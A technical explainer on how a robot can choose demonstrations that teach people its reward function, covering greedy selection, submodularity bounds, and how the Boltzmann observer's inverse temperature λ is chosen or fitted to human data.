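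Participants saw the examples in the order the algorithm selected them. The order doesn't affect the modeled observer's final belief, but it may matter to a person. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar loop, which samples beliefs a person might hold and picks the demonstration that would add most to their knowledge. It also introduces the features gradually, at first excluding any demonstration that reveals anything about certain features, then bringing those demonstrations back in stages once the simpler ones add no new information.

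### How close greedy selection comes to the best set

Greedy selection can miss the best set. In an invented case, an observer who eliminates candidates outright considers θ* and six wrong candidates. Example A eliminates candidates 1, 2, 4 and 5, example B eliminates 1, 2 and 3, and example C eliminates 4, 5 and 6. A greedy robot that can show two examples picks A first because it eliminates the most, then adds B or C. One wrong candidate survives, so the observer's belief in θ* is one half. Showing B and C would have made the observer certain of θ*.

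A well-known theorem limits how badly this can go if the quantity the robot is trying to increase is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding an example never lowers the quantity. Submodular means that an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, illustrates submodularity with coffee and tea. Either will wake you up, so coffee is worth less to someone who has already had tea.

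If both properties hold, and the quantity is zero when there are no examples, a greedy choice of k examples achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k examples would achieve. In any round, adding all k of the best examples to those already chosen would close the remaining gap to the best score. Because returns diminish, at least one of those k examples would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k rounds, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

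Huang and colleagues claim near-optimality only for observers who start with equal belief in all candidates and eliminate them outright. In the thesis, the growing quantity is the number of eliminated candidates. An example eliminates the same candidates whenever the robot shows it, but earlier examples may already have eliminated some of them, so showing it later never adds more to this number than showing it earlier.

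The 2017 paper instead applies the argument to the negative of the total belief in wrong candidates. This equals the belief in θ* minus 1, which isn't submodular. If three examples each eliminate one of three wrong candidates, the belief in θ* rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then to 1/2 and then to 1, so each example adds more than the one before. The thesis's version is correct. The algorithm selects the same examples either way, because eliminating more candidates always raises the belief in θ*, but the 63% guarantee applies to the number of candidates eliminated, not to the belief.

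The guarantee also extends to the unnormalised Boltzmann observer. The quantity to increase is the total weight that the examples have removed from wrong candidates, which is the starting value of S minus its current value:

F = Σ [1 − exp(−λ · G(θ))].

The function 1 − exp(−z) is concave, so it rises more slowly as z grows. Here z is λ times a sum of non-negative gaps. According to the survey, a concave function of a sum of non-negative amounts is submodular, and 1 − exp(−z) is one of its worked cases. The sum of such functions over the candidates is also submodular. F is also monotone, because no example can restore weight to a wrong candidate. Greedy selection therefore removes at least 63% as much weight as the best set of the same size.

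The theorem gives little assurance about the observer's final belief, although greedy selection may do far better than its worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong candidates and the best ten examples would reduce S from 1,000 to 1, for a belief of 0.5. The theorem guarantees only that ten greedy examples will reduce S to at most about 369, for a belief of about 0.003. The bound improves quickly with more examples, because after m greedy examples the gap between S and the value reached by the best ten is at most e^(−m/10) times the initial gap. But it takes 70 examples to guarantee an S of 2 or less, and Huang's limit is ten.

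### An earlier version for teaching people to sort images

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, had already used a similar argument. They wanted to teach online workers to label images, for instance as butterflies or moths. Their modeled learner holds one rule for telling the images apart until an example contradicts it, then jumps at random to another, favouring rules that fit the examples so far. When an example contradicts a rule, the rule's weight shrinks by a factor of

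1 / (1 + exp(α · c)),

where c is how confidently the rule gave the wrong label. The parameter α plays the part of λ, and as it grows without limit, the learner comes to eliminate contradicted rules outright. An example that agrees with a rule leaves its weight unchanged. The correct rule therefore always keeps its full weight, like θ* under the unnormalised Boltzmann rule.

The teacher aims to reduce the learner's expected error with as few examples as possible. Singla and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They made it manageable by not rescaling the learner's beliefs to add up to 1. The objective is then the weight removed from wrong rules, which is submodular, and they chose examples greedily to increase it. This is the same simplification as using S instead of 1/(1 + S).

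Their theorem bounds the number of examples that greedy selection needs to reduce the expected error to ε. If p is the learner's prior probability for the correct rule, greedy selection needs at most ln(1/(pε)) times as many examples as the smallest set that achieves an expected error of pε/2. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is about nine times as many as the smallest set that achieves an error of 0.00005. The bound is loose for the same reason as before. When there are many wrong candidates, even a small fraction of their combined weight can outweigh the correct rule.

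In Singla and colleagues' model, a contradicted rule always loses at least half its weight, whereas the Boltzmann observer takes almost no weight from a candidate reward with a tiny gap. They also multiply each wrong rule's weight by the share of images it would mislabel, so that the teacher concentrates on the most harmful mistakes. A robot's designer could similarly multiply each term of S by how badly that candidate would mispredict the robot's behavior. Near-copies of θ* would then no longer lower the score, and the guarantee would still hold because non-negative multipliers preserve submodularity.

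Researchers who teach rewards to computer programs have often kept the simpler, exact-inference learner. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats choosing demonstrations for this learner as a set-cover problem. The robot's full behaviour places a set of constraints on the weights, each demonstration covers some of them, and the teacher looks for the fewest demonstrations that together cover them all.

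*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several environments. The algorithm greedily picks environments that together reveal all the constraints, then picks demonstrations or other feedback within them. In one set of simulated grid worlds, learners taught this way performed perfectly in layouts they had not seen, while learners given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not. Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if no two trajectories there differ in some feature that matters elsewhere. This supports choosing among many environments, as in the driving study, instead of varying only the start, as in Huang's grid world.

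### Why the guarantee can fail for the normalised likelihood

The argument for the Boltzmann observer depends on evidence against a wrong candidate never being negative. Under the normalised likelihood, which divides each score by the sum N(θ) over all possible trajectories, one example raises the log-odds against θ by

λ · gap(θ, ξ) + ln N(θ) − ln N(θ*).

This is negative when the gap is small and θ leaves the robot with fewer good alternatives than θ* does. The belief in θ* is still 1/(1 + S) if we define each term of S as the candidate's likelihood divided by the likelihood of θ*, but these terms can now grow. The two mud environments illustrate this.

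| Examples shown | S, unnormalised | S, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Going round | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| Crossing | 2.14 | 2.81 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Without normalising, the crossing lowers S by 0.86 whether the robot shows it first or second. With normalising, it lowers S by only 0.19 if shown first but by 0.96 if shown after the detour, so F has increasing returns here and is not submodular. The crossing is strong evidence against a mud cost of 6, but it also makes costs of 0 and 1 about a third more likely relative to the true cost of 3. This matters little if the detour has already removed most of the weight from those two candidates.

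F is not monotone either. Showing the detour a second time raises the normalised S from 1.87 to 1.97, because it adds more weight to a mud cost of 6 than it removes from the other wrong candidates.

The greedy algorithm still runs with the normalised likelihood, and it stops before adding an example that would lower the belief in θ*. But it could stop too soon, when two more examples would help together although neither would help alone. The survey describes weaker guarantees for functions that are close to submodular, but they depend on a measure of closeness that is generally hard to compute. Huang and colleagues report that normalising gave very similar results, which suggests that the problem was small in their driving environments.

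## How the temperature changes which examples are chosen

A robot that follows the greedy rule picks the example that makes S smallest, and S depends on λ. Two observers with the same candidates and the same reward gaps can therefore need different examples if one is more cautious than the other.

Suppose the robot will show one example to an observer who starts with equal belief in θ* and m wrong candidates. S is then the sum of exp(−λ · gap(θ, ξ)) over the wrong candidates. The best example is the one with the largest average gap when λ is very small, and the one whose smallest gap is largest when λ is very large.

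### The two limits

When λ times every gap is well below 1, the exponential is close to a straight line, exp(−x) ≈ 1 − x, which gives

S ≈ m − λ · (sum of the gaps).

Since m and λ are the same for every example, the example with the largest sum of gaps, and therefore the largest average gap, has the smallest S. The spread of the gaps over the candidates doesn't matter, so a gap of 10 against one candidate and zero against nine others counts as much as a gap of 1 against all ten. The next term in the expansion, λ²/2 times the sum of the squared gaps, increases S. For the same average gap, this term is larger when the gaps are uneven, so as λ rises, examples with even gaps start to have a smaller S than those with uneven gaps.

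When λ is large, the candidate with the smallest gap supplies nearly all of S. If that gap is g, its term is exp(−λg), and none of the m terms is larger, so

exp(−λg) ≤ S ≤ m · exp(−λg).

One example is certain to rank above another if λ times the difference between their smallest gaps exceeds ln m, where m is the number of wrong candidates. With 1,000 wrong candidates, ln m is about 6.9.

A wrong candidate with a gap of zero adds 1 to S at any λ. At high λ, the robot therefore picks the example that leaves the fewest wrong candidates with a zero gap, and compares the smallest of the remaining gaps only to break ties. For an exact-inference observer, S is just the number of wrong candidates with a zero gap, so there is no tie-break. Any example that gives every wrong candidate a gap above zero brings S to zero, however small the gaps are, so many examples can tie for best.

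Between the limits, S behaves as if every wrong candidate had the same effective gap,

−(1/λ) · ln(S/m),

which falls from the average gap to the smallest gap as λ rises. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the same formula as a way of combining a model's errors on many data points. Their version has a parameter t, the tilt, which corresponds to −λ. They show that the formula gives the ordinary average at a tilt of zero and approaches the minimum as the tilt goes to minus infinity.

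### Three examples compared

In a hypothetical case, the observer considers θ* and two wrong candidates, and initially gives each a probability of one third. The robot can show example A, B or C. The table shows the observer's belief in θ* after seeing each one.

| Observer | A (gaps 10 and 0.5) | B (gaps 3 and 3) | C (gaps 0.2 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| λ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
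| λ = 20 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.96 |
| Exact inference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A has the larger average gap, 5.25 compared with 3 for B, and is the best choice for the most cautious observer. B becomes the best choice once λ passes about 0.24; its smallest gap is 3, compared with 0.5 for A.

At λ = 1, A reduces the first wrong candidate's weight almost to zero but leaves the second with a weight of 0.61. Making the gap of 10 larger would not help, because the second candidate alone keeps the belief in θ* below 0.63. B leaves each wrong candidate with a weight of 0.05.

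At λ = 20, B is still better in theory, but both beliefs are above 0.9999. When λ is above about 74, double-precision arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1, so a program that compares beliefs would wrongly find a tie. Comparing ln S instead avoids the problem.

C has smaller gaps than A and B against both candidates, so it is not the best choice for a Boltzmann observer at any value of λ. But a robot that assumes exact inference has no reason to prefer A or B to C, and might pick C because it comes first in the list. If the real observer's λ were 1, C would raise their belief in θ* only from 0.33 to 0.38.

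Such ties were common in the driving study. Huang and colleagues generated a list of examples for each of their observer models, plus one from eight random environments. The simulated exact-inference observer learned perfectly from every list, including the random one, although two thirds of the available environments involve no interaction with the other car. The other simulated observers learned very little from the random list. Huang and colleagues concluded that exact inference probably doesn't describe real people, who are likely to learn more from some examples than from others.

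### What a large gap looks like

The gap can be split into two parts. Let ξ_θ be the best trajectory under a wrong candidate θ, and let the margin be the amount by which the robot's trajectory ξ beats ξ_θ under the true reward θ*. Then

gap(θ, ξ) = (θ − θ*) · [μ(ξ_θ) − μ(ξ)] − margin.

The margin is never negative, because ξ is the best trajectory under θ*. The gap can therefore be large only if the two trajectories differ greatly in the features whose weights are wrong in the candidate. A small margin also helps, meaning that ξ is only slightly better than the alternative under θ*.

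For example, the delivery robot loses 1 point per step and 3 for crossing mud. For simplicity, we assume that a detour can have any length. The table gives the gap when the robot goes around the mud.

| Cost of the detour | Gap if mud is free | Gap if mud costs 1 | Gap if mud costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Every gap either grows with the detour or stays at zero until the detour's penalty reaches 3, when the robot starts to cross the mud instead. The longest detour the robot will still take is therefore the best evidence against candidates that penalize mud too little and, by the same reasoning, the shortest detour it refuses is the best evidence against those that penalize mud too much. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar pair of demonstrations, in which a robot goes round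 mud when the detour takes two steps and drives through it when the detour would take four.

The equivalent for a car is a tight merge. Huang and colleagues contrast a car that speeds up and cuts in front of another with a car that moves into an empty lane. A cautious driver would never cut in, so that manoeuvre has a large reward gap under every cautious candidate. Cautious and aggressive drivers would move into the empty lane in the same way. As the space in front of the other car shrinks, the reward gap under the cautious candidates grows, up to the point where the robot itself would brake and merge behind.

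Large gaps suit an observer who has trouble comparing total rewards. With λ = 1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of θ* by about 1.2, but a gap of 5 multiplies them by about 148. A passenger may not notice a car keeping slightly further from its neighbour than a hurried driver would, but is likely to notice it squeezing into a space that most drivers would not enter.

The small margin is a weakness if the observer misjudges the scene. Suppose the robot takes a detour that costs 2.9, but the observer thinks it costs 3.5. Going round then looks like a mistake under the true mud cost of 3, with a gap of 0.5, but correct under a mud cost of 6, so the example would lower the observer's belief in θ*. The same misjudgement would not have this effect if the detour really cost 2. A designer who doubts that people can see the scene accurately might therefore prefer a somewhat smaller gap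 and a wider margin, although the selection rule does not reward this.

### Extreme candidates and the scale of the weights

The average gap is misleading when a few candidates have very large gaps. Li and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a set of points that includes some outliers, which pull the ordinary average towards them. A negative tilt reduces their influence. In teaching, a single candidate with a gap of 500 adds 0.5 to the average over 1,000 candidates, which could be enough to decide which example a low-λ robot shows. That candidate might be one that no real passenger would consider, such as a reward function that rewards collisions.

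The choice of example can also depend on the units, because a candidate's gaps grow with its weights. Dividing all of the first wrong candidate's weights by ten would change A's gaps to 1 and 0.5, and B's to 0.3 and 3. B would then have the larger average gap, but A's smallest gap would be larger than B's. The robot would choose B for cautious observers and switch to A at a λ of about 1.7, which reverses the original pattern. An exact-inference observer would be unaffected, because rescaling never turns a positive gap into zero.

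There is more than one reasonable way to put the candidates on a common scale. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* scales every weight vector to length 1, so the squares of its weights add up to 1. The earlier calculations for the delivery robot instead fixed the penalty for a step at 1. With that fixed penalty and possible mud costs of 0, 1, 3 and 6, the average gap for the two-step detour is 1.5 times that for the refusal to take four extra steps. With vectors of length 1, it is about eight times that for the refusal. Scaling the vectors to length 1 shrinks the gaps of candidates with a high mud cost, so a low-λ robot has even less reason to show that the mud cost is not very high.

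A prior can also limit the influence of extreme candidates. If the observer starts with unequal beliefs in the candidates, each term of S is multiplied by that candidate's prior probability, and a low-λ robot maximises a weighted average of the gaps. A designer could give little weight to rewards that people are unlikely to imagine. At high λ the prior makes almost no difference unless it gives a candidate zero probability, because the exponential outweighs any fixed nonzero multiplier.

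At high λ, the robot can also choose an example that separates θ* from a near-copy, even when another example would do more to correct a serious misunderstanding. This happens because the smallest gap often belongs to a candidate very close to θ*. Such a candidate may predict the robot's behaviour almost as well as θ* does. Weighting each term by how harmful the mistake is would help at moderate λ, but these weights lose influence at high λ, just as the prior does.

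Low λ also leads to one-sided lists. When every term of S is close to a straight line, the examples' contributions roughly add up, so the robot gains almost nothing by choosing examples that complement one another. With λ = 0.01 and the four mud costs, a greedy robot allowed to repeat examples would show the two-step detour 25 times before it showed itself crossing the mud, so a list of ten examples would contain no evidence that mud costs less than 6. With λ = 1, the crossing is the second example it shows.

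### Fine trade-offs

It is hard to teach an observer to distinguish θ* from a nearby θ, because θ − θ* is small and so the gap is small too, unless the two trajectories have very different feature totals. With λ = 1 and a gap of 0.1, each showing multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The robot would have to show the example 30 times to move the observer from even odds to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

Even that figure depends on counting each repeat as fresh evidence, which people may not do. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a similar flaw in its own algorithm, which treats a second showing of a demonstration as just as informative as the first. But it also suggests that people can benefit from redundant examples that reinforce a concept, so repeats probably help somewhat. Thirty different environments with a gap of 0.1 in each would be better evidence than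 one environment shown 30 times, but few passengers would watch 30 demonstrations of either kind.

A designer can sometimes enlarge a fine distinction by enlarging the scene. If the straight route crosses four patches of mud instead of one, the robot will accept a detour that costs almost 12, and the gap under a mud cost of 2 rises from almost 1 to almost 4. This may not help a person as much as the model predicts, because people often judge differences in proportion to the size of the things they are comparing. A gap of 4 between two long routes may be no easier to see than a gap of 1 between two short ones.

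People seem to struggle with fine trade-offs. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two studies in which a total of 162 participants watched a robot in small grid worlds and then predicted its route in new ones. The hardest tests often required adding up the rewards exactly, and every group averaged less than half right on them. In the first study, one group saw only the demonstrations from which an exact-inference learner would learn the most, which tend to lie on the boundary between two decisions. This group got 61% of all the tests right, compared with 65% and 67% for groups who saw less informative demonstrations. These differences were not statistically significant, and each group had only 18 people, but participants also tended to rate the demonstrations that were most informative to an exact-inference learner as less informative.

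Subtle examples did better in the second study, where everyone saw five demonstrations instead of two or three. People who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46% of the hard tests right, compared with 34% for people whose demonstrations built up from easy to hard. Some of that advantage may have come from imitation, since the hard tests resembled the highly informative demonstrations.

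Narayan wrote that people's understanding of nuanced robot behaviour from demonstrations seems to have a limit, even after researchers have tried several ways of helping them. If so, a robot that favours large gaps loses less than the model implies, because people might have missed many of the fine distinctions anyway. Favouring large gaps would still be a poor way to teach someone whose job depends on those distinctions, such as an engineer certifying the robot.

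### How many examples the robot shows

The inverse temperature λ also affects how many examples the list needs. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong candidates, and every example has the same gap g against each of them. After n examples, S is 1,000 · exp(−nλg), so the belief in θ* reaches 0.95 once n is at least 9.85/(λg).

| λ × gap | Belief after one example | Belief after ten examples | Examples needed for 0.95 |
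|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.02 | about 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.96 | about 1 | 1 |

When λ is very low, almost every environment is uninformative, and ten examples barely change the observer's belief. When λ is very high, one or a few examples bring the observer's belief in the correct reward function so close to 1 that the program finds no further improvement and stops. With a limit of ten examples, the robot teaches well and still needs more than one example only if λ falls within a roughly tenfold range. Huang and colleagues used this to choose λ, reasoning that people are teachable but need more than one or two examples.

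The gaps for a real example vary between candidates, so even an observer with a very high λ may need several examples. The number depends on how often different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. This is common in a grid world. For example, the delivery robot would take the two-step detour whether the penalty for mud was 3 or 6. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the smallest set from which such an observer could learn everything it was able to learn contained two demonstrations in two of the grid worlds and three in the other.

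A car moves through continuous space, and a slight change in its priorities can slightly shift its best path. In the driving study, the exact-inference model picked a single example. Huang and colleagues explain that in that environment, the best trajectory under every wrong candidate reward function differed at least slightly from the robot's.

Huang simulated observers who were more or less cautious than the robot assumed. Observers with half the assumed λ learned almost nothing from any of the lists. Observers with twice the assumed λ learned well from all the lists designed for approximate observers who compare rewards or positions, but still couldn't learn from the single exact-inference example.

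Halving λ lowers the belief in θ* so much because there are so many candidates. It replaces each candidate's weight with its square root. If 1,000 wrong candidates have equal weights and the belief in θ* is 0.95, each weight is about 0.00005. Its square root is about 0.007, but 1,000 such weights add up to about 7, so the belief drops to 0.12. In the model, showing the whole list twice would restore the belief to 0.95, since doubling every gap has the same effect as doubling λ.

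Caution also affects the order in which a greedy robot shows examples. For an observer with λ = 0.1, a robot choosing between A and B shows A first, because A's gap of 10 takes so much weight from the first wrong candidate. The second wrong candidate then has most of the remaining weight, so the robot shows B from then on. Early examples tend to take weight from candidates far from the truth, leaving the closer ones for later.

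Singla and colleagues found a similar progression when they taught people to classify images. Their algorithm for cautious learners began with easy images and moved on to harder ones, without being programmed to do so. An algorithm that assumed learners eliminate rules outright began with hard images. Workers taught by the first algorithm made fewer mistakes on new images, and the difference was significant for drawings of insects and photographs of woodpeckers. This supports planning for a cautious learner, at least in tasks where each example has a single correct label.

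An example with a large gap can still be hard to understand. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* tested demonstrations that differed strongly from what a learner would expect at that point. Its final analysis included 212 participants. Compared with an earlier method, these demonstrations raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83%, and participants found the demonstrations more effortful. The first few may have been too surprising to understand. This evidence is indirect because the algorithm measured how many possible weights a demonstration ruled out and ignored the size of the gaps.

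Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, responded by adding information in smaller steps. Their robot first shows that the penalty for mud is at least a certain amount, then that it is at most a certain amount, and tests the person before moving on. If the person gets a test wrong, the robot corrects them and shows another demonstration aimed at the mistake. In their user study, the routes people predicted earned less reward than the best routes, but the shortfall was 43% smaller than with a baseline. Because the method also includes tests and corrections, this result doesn't show how much the choice of examples contributed.

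## How the temperature is set or fitted

Because λ always multiplies a reward gap, its value can't be interpreted until the designer fixes the scale of the rewards. An observer with λ = 1 could be very cautious in one study and almost exact in another with a different reward scale.

### The scale of the rewards

λ has a meaning only if the designer fixes the scale of the weight vectors and the units of the features. The designer can fix the scale by giving every weight vector a length of 1 or by fixing one of its weights. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) uses vectors of length 1 in a study in which people taught a robot where to put cutlery and a cup around a plate.

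No single factor converts λ from one convention to the other. For the delivery robot, switching from a fixed step cost to vectors of length 1 leaves the gap for the two-step detour at 2 under the free-mud candidate, but shrinks the gap for crossing the mud from 2 to 0.33 under the candidate with a mud cost of 6. To lower both candidates as much as before, the observer would need a λ of 1 for free mud and about 6 for costly mud.

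The units of the features matter too. In the driving study, Huang and colleagues rescaled four of the five features (acceleration, change of speed, turning and distance from the goal) to run from 0 to 1 across all trajectories. This makes those features comparable, but the effect of a given λ then depends on the set of trajectories. One extreme swerve would widen the range for turning and so shrink every other trajectory's turning score.

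They left the fifth feature, closeness to the other car, in its original units because it depends on the environment. Its true weight is −64, while the other four weights lie between −0.1 and −1. Measuring closeness at twice as many moments would roughly double its total, so with the same weights the modeled observer would draw sharper conclusions about safety, even though the driving would look the same to a passenger.

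λ is more portable when reported as the gap that halves a rival's odds against θ*, which is about 0.69/λ. A designer can express that gap as something a person could see, such as a detour of a certain length, and ask whether seeing it would make the person twice as confident in θ* relative to the rival.

### A rule that uses no human data

Huang and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose λ separately for each of their approximate observer models. They tried the powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and generated a list of examples for each. They kept a value only if the modeled observer's belief in θ* rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. They then chose the remaining value whose list had the most distinct examples.

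The rule reflects a belief that people can be taught but are inexact, and it uses no data from people. The required rise of 0.1 rules out observers who barely learn and those who learn nearly everything from the first example. Counting distinct examples then favours an observer who benefits from a long lesson.

A simplified case shows which observers the rule favors. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong candidates, the robot can show ten different examples, and every example has the same gap against each wrong candidate.

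| λ × gap | Belief after the first example | Belief after the tenth | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.002 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.13 | about 1 | Yes |
| 50 | about 1 | about 1 | No |

Two values of λ pass. At 5, the program stops after nine examples because the belief has reached 1 to the limit of the computer's precision. At 0.5, it uses all ten, so the rule picks 0.5, even though the observer's belief is then only 0.13. Real gaps vary, so the driving study may not have come out this way, but favouring long lists tends to push λ towards the lowest value at which teaching still works.

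The rule has the advantage of adjusting to the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all the weights by ten, the chosen λ moves one step down the grid. But the chosen λ also depends on factors unrelated to the audience, including the number of candidates, the available environments and θ* itself. For example, the same passengers could get a different λ if the car had a different θ*.

The grid is also coarse, so even the grid value closest to a person's true λ could be off by a factor of about three.

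### When the assumed value is wrong

In Huang's simulations, observers with half the assumed λ learned almost nothing, while those with twice the assumed λ learned well from most lists. The simplified case is similar. If the designer assumes that λ times the gap is 0.5, a person for whom it is actually 0.25 ends with a belief of 0.01, and a person for whom it is 1 ends with a belief of 0.96.

Under the unnormalised likelihood, raising λ never lowers the belief in θ* for a fixed list of examples. That belief is 1/(1 + S), where S has one term, exp(−λ · G(θ)), for each wrong candidate θ, and G(θ) is the candidate's total gap. No G(θ) is negative, so no term of S grows as λ rises.

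The normalised likelihood gives no such guarantee. Suppose the true mud cost is 3, the observer is choosing between 3 and 6, and the delivery robot takes the two-step detour. Under this likelihood, the observer's belief in the true cost is 0.5 when λ is zero, falls to 0.41 when λ is 0.5, and rises back towards 0.5 as λ becomes very large.

For the unnormalised observer, the result gives a designer some reason to assume a low λ. If real people are at least as sharp as the assumed observer and see the scene correctly, they will end with at least as much belief in θ* as the program computes. They need to see the scene correctly because a sharper observer who misjudges a distance may reject θ* more firmly.

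Choosing a low λ to be cautious makes the lesson longer. If a designer halves the assumed λ, the robot may need up to twice as many examples to reach the same computed belief, and exactly twice as many, apart from rounding, when all the gaps are equal. In that case, a ten-minute introduction to a car would take twenty minutes, and passengers who were sharper than assumed would gain little from the second half.

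Assuming a low λ can also lead the robot to choose worse examples. In the earlier comparison of examples A and B, a robot that assumes λ = 0.1 shows A. If the person's real λ is 1, A gives a belief of 0.62, while B would have given 0.91. A robot that assumes λ = 1 shows B. If the person's real λ is 0.1, B gives a belief of 0.40, while A would have given 0.43. In this case, assuming too low a λ reduces the person's belief by about ten times as much as assuming too high a λ.

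A designer could use two values of λ, a mid-range estimate to rank the examples and a lower one to decide when the lesson is long enough. Huang and colleagues use the same λ for both purposes.

### Fitting λ to people's predictions

A more direct method is to estimate λ from people. The experimenter shows participants some examples, then asks them to predict what the robot will do in new environments. In the driving study, for instance, participants chose among four possible trajectories in each of six tests. For any value of λ, the model gives the probability of an answer a:

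P(a | examples, λ) = Σ P(θ | examples, λ) · P(a | θ).

The sum runs over all candidate values of θ. The first factor is the observer's belief in θ after the examples, and P(a | θ) is the chance that someone who believed in θ would give answer a. The experimenter multiplies these sums across all participants and questions and picks the λ that makes the product largest. Huang used a formula like this to compare observer models with participants' ratings.

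It may be hard to estimate λ from right and wrong answers alone. If the observer starts with equal belief in all candidates and uses the unnormalised likelihood, λ doesn't change how the candidates rank by probability. The candidate with the smallest total gap is always the most probable, and θ* is always first or tied for first. A person who answered using only the most probable candidate would therefore give the same answers at any λ. Because λ affects only how sure people are, an experiment to fit it needs confidence ratings or answers that vary with confidence. Huang and colleagues asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 7 for each of the four trajectories.

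The choice of examples matters as well. The table compares two observers who start with even odds between θ* and one rival.

| Gap of the example | Belief in θ* if λ = 0.5 | Belief in θ* if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.99 | about 1 |

An example with a gap of 10 convinces both observers, so their answers would hardly differ. The examples that teach best are therefore poor for measuring λ. An experimenter who reused the robot's chosen lists would get an imprecise estimate of λ, and including examples with moderate gaps would improve it.

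### Noise in the inference and noise in the answers

People also give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to how they learn, such as misreading a question, clicking the wrong trajectory or losing attention. If the experimenter leaves such mistakes out of P(a | θ), the fitted λ will be too low.

Suppose θ* and its only rival predict different answers, and people give each answer with probability equal to their belief in it, except that some guess at random part of the time. Three quite different observers could then be right equally often after an example with a gap of 1.

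| Observer | Correct after a gap of 1 | Correct after a gap of 2 | Correct after a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, never guesses | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| λ = 2, guesses on 39% of questions | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Exact inference, guesses on 54% of questions | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Data from the weakest example alone would not distinguish these observers, however much was collected. Stronger examples do, because guessing limits accuracy however strong the evidence is, while a low λ only makes accuracy rise more slowly as the evidence gets stronger. An experiment therefore needs examples of several strengths.

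As another check, the experimenter tells a control group the robot's priorities directly and gives them the same test. They have nothing to infer, so their mistakes measure the noise in the answers. This works only for rewards that people can apply once they know them, such as a rule that a robot will take at most two extra steps to avoid mud. Narayan reported that numerical rewards overwhelm people in complex tasks, so a control group given such rewards would make mistakes that the main group might not.

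### Values from cognitive science

Cognitive scientists have used similar parameters for years, but often to describe the person acting instead of the person watching. Ho and colleagues, who compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else, report values of this parameter for both of their experiments. They call their parameter, λ, an inverse temperature, but their formula divides rewards by it, so it is a temperature. Its reciprocal corresponds to the λ of the Boltzmann observer.

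In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. The researchers set the temperature to 2 (λ = 0.5) to generate the model's predictions.

The second experiment used a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Ho and colleagues fitted two models to the paths of 58 people. The first is an ordinary planner that chooses paths only to earn points. The second is a teaching model that chooses paths that would help an imagined observer work out which colours are safe. Its temperature describes how noisy that observer expects the demonstrator to be.

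| Model | What participants were doing | Fitted temperatures | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | Performing the task | 0.02 to 0.04 | 25 to 50 |
| Ordinary planner | Showing the task | 0.02 to 0.30 | 3.3 to 50 |
| Teaching model | Performing the task | 0.05 to 0.20 | 5 to 20 |
| Teaching model | Showing the task | 0.05 to 0.20 | 5 to 20 |

The researchers chose the values that gave the highest median likelihood across participants. Using the median limits the influence of a few people who wandered for more than 25 steps. In the showing condition, all eight of the teaching model's fitted temperatures were either 0.05 or 0.20. This suggests that the search covered only a few values, so the temperatures are better read as rough magnitudes than as precise estimates.

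These values still imply an observer who becomes confident from little evidence. With λ = 5, a loss of 2 points lowers a candidate's weight by a factor of about 22,000. If a demonstrator stepped on an orange tile that they could easily have avoided, the imagined observer would be almost certain after one step that orange was safe. Real observers may be much less certain, since Ho and colleagues fitted these values to the demonstrators' paths and not to anyone's judgements about those paths.

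The ordinary planner's results also show how a fitted temperature can hide a wrong model. For four of the eight reward functions, its temperature was higher when people were showing the task. People were deliberately looping over safe tiles to point them out, not behaving more randomly, but a model that leaves out teaching can only fit these loops as noise. Similarly, if people learn from a robot by some method other than weighing reward gaps, fitting the Boltzmann model may make them look cautious.

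*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, a 2018 follow-up by Ho, Littman and colleagues, tested observers. Some participants were told that the behaviour they were watching was meant to communicate, and others were told that it was not. Participants learned better when the demonstrator had intended to teach, and also when they interpreted the behaviour as teaching. A λ measured on people who think they are watching ordinary driving may therefore be too low for people who know that the car chose the clips for them.

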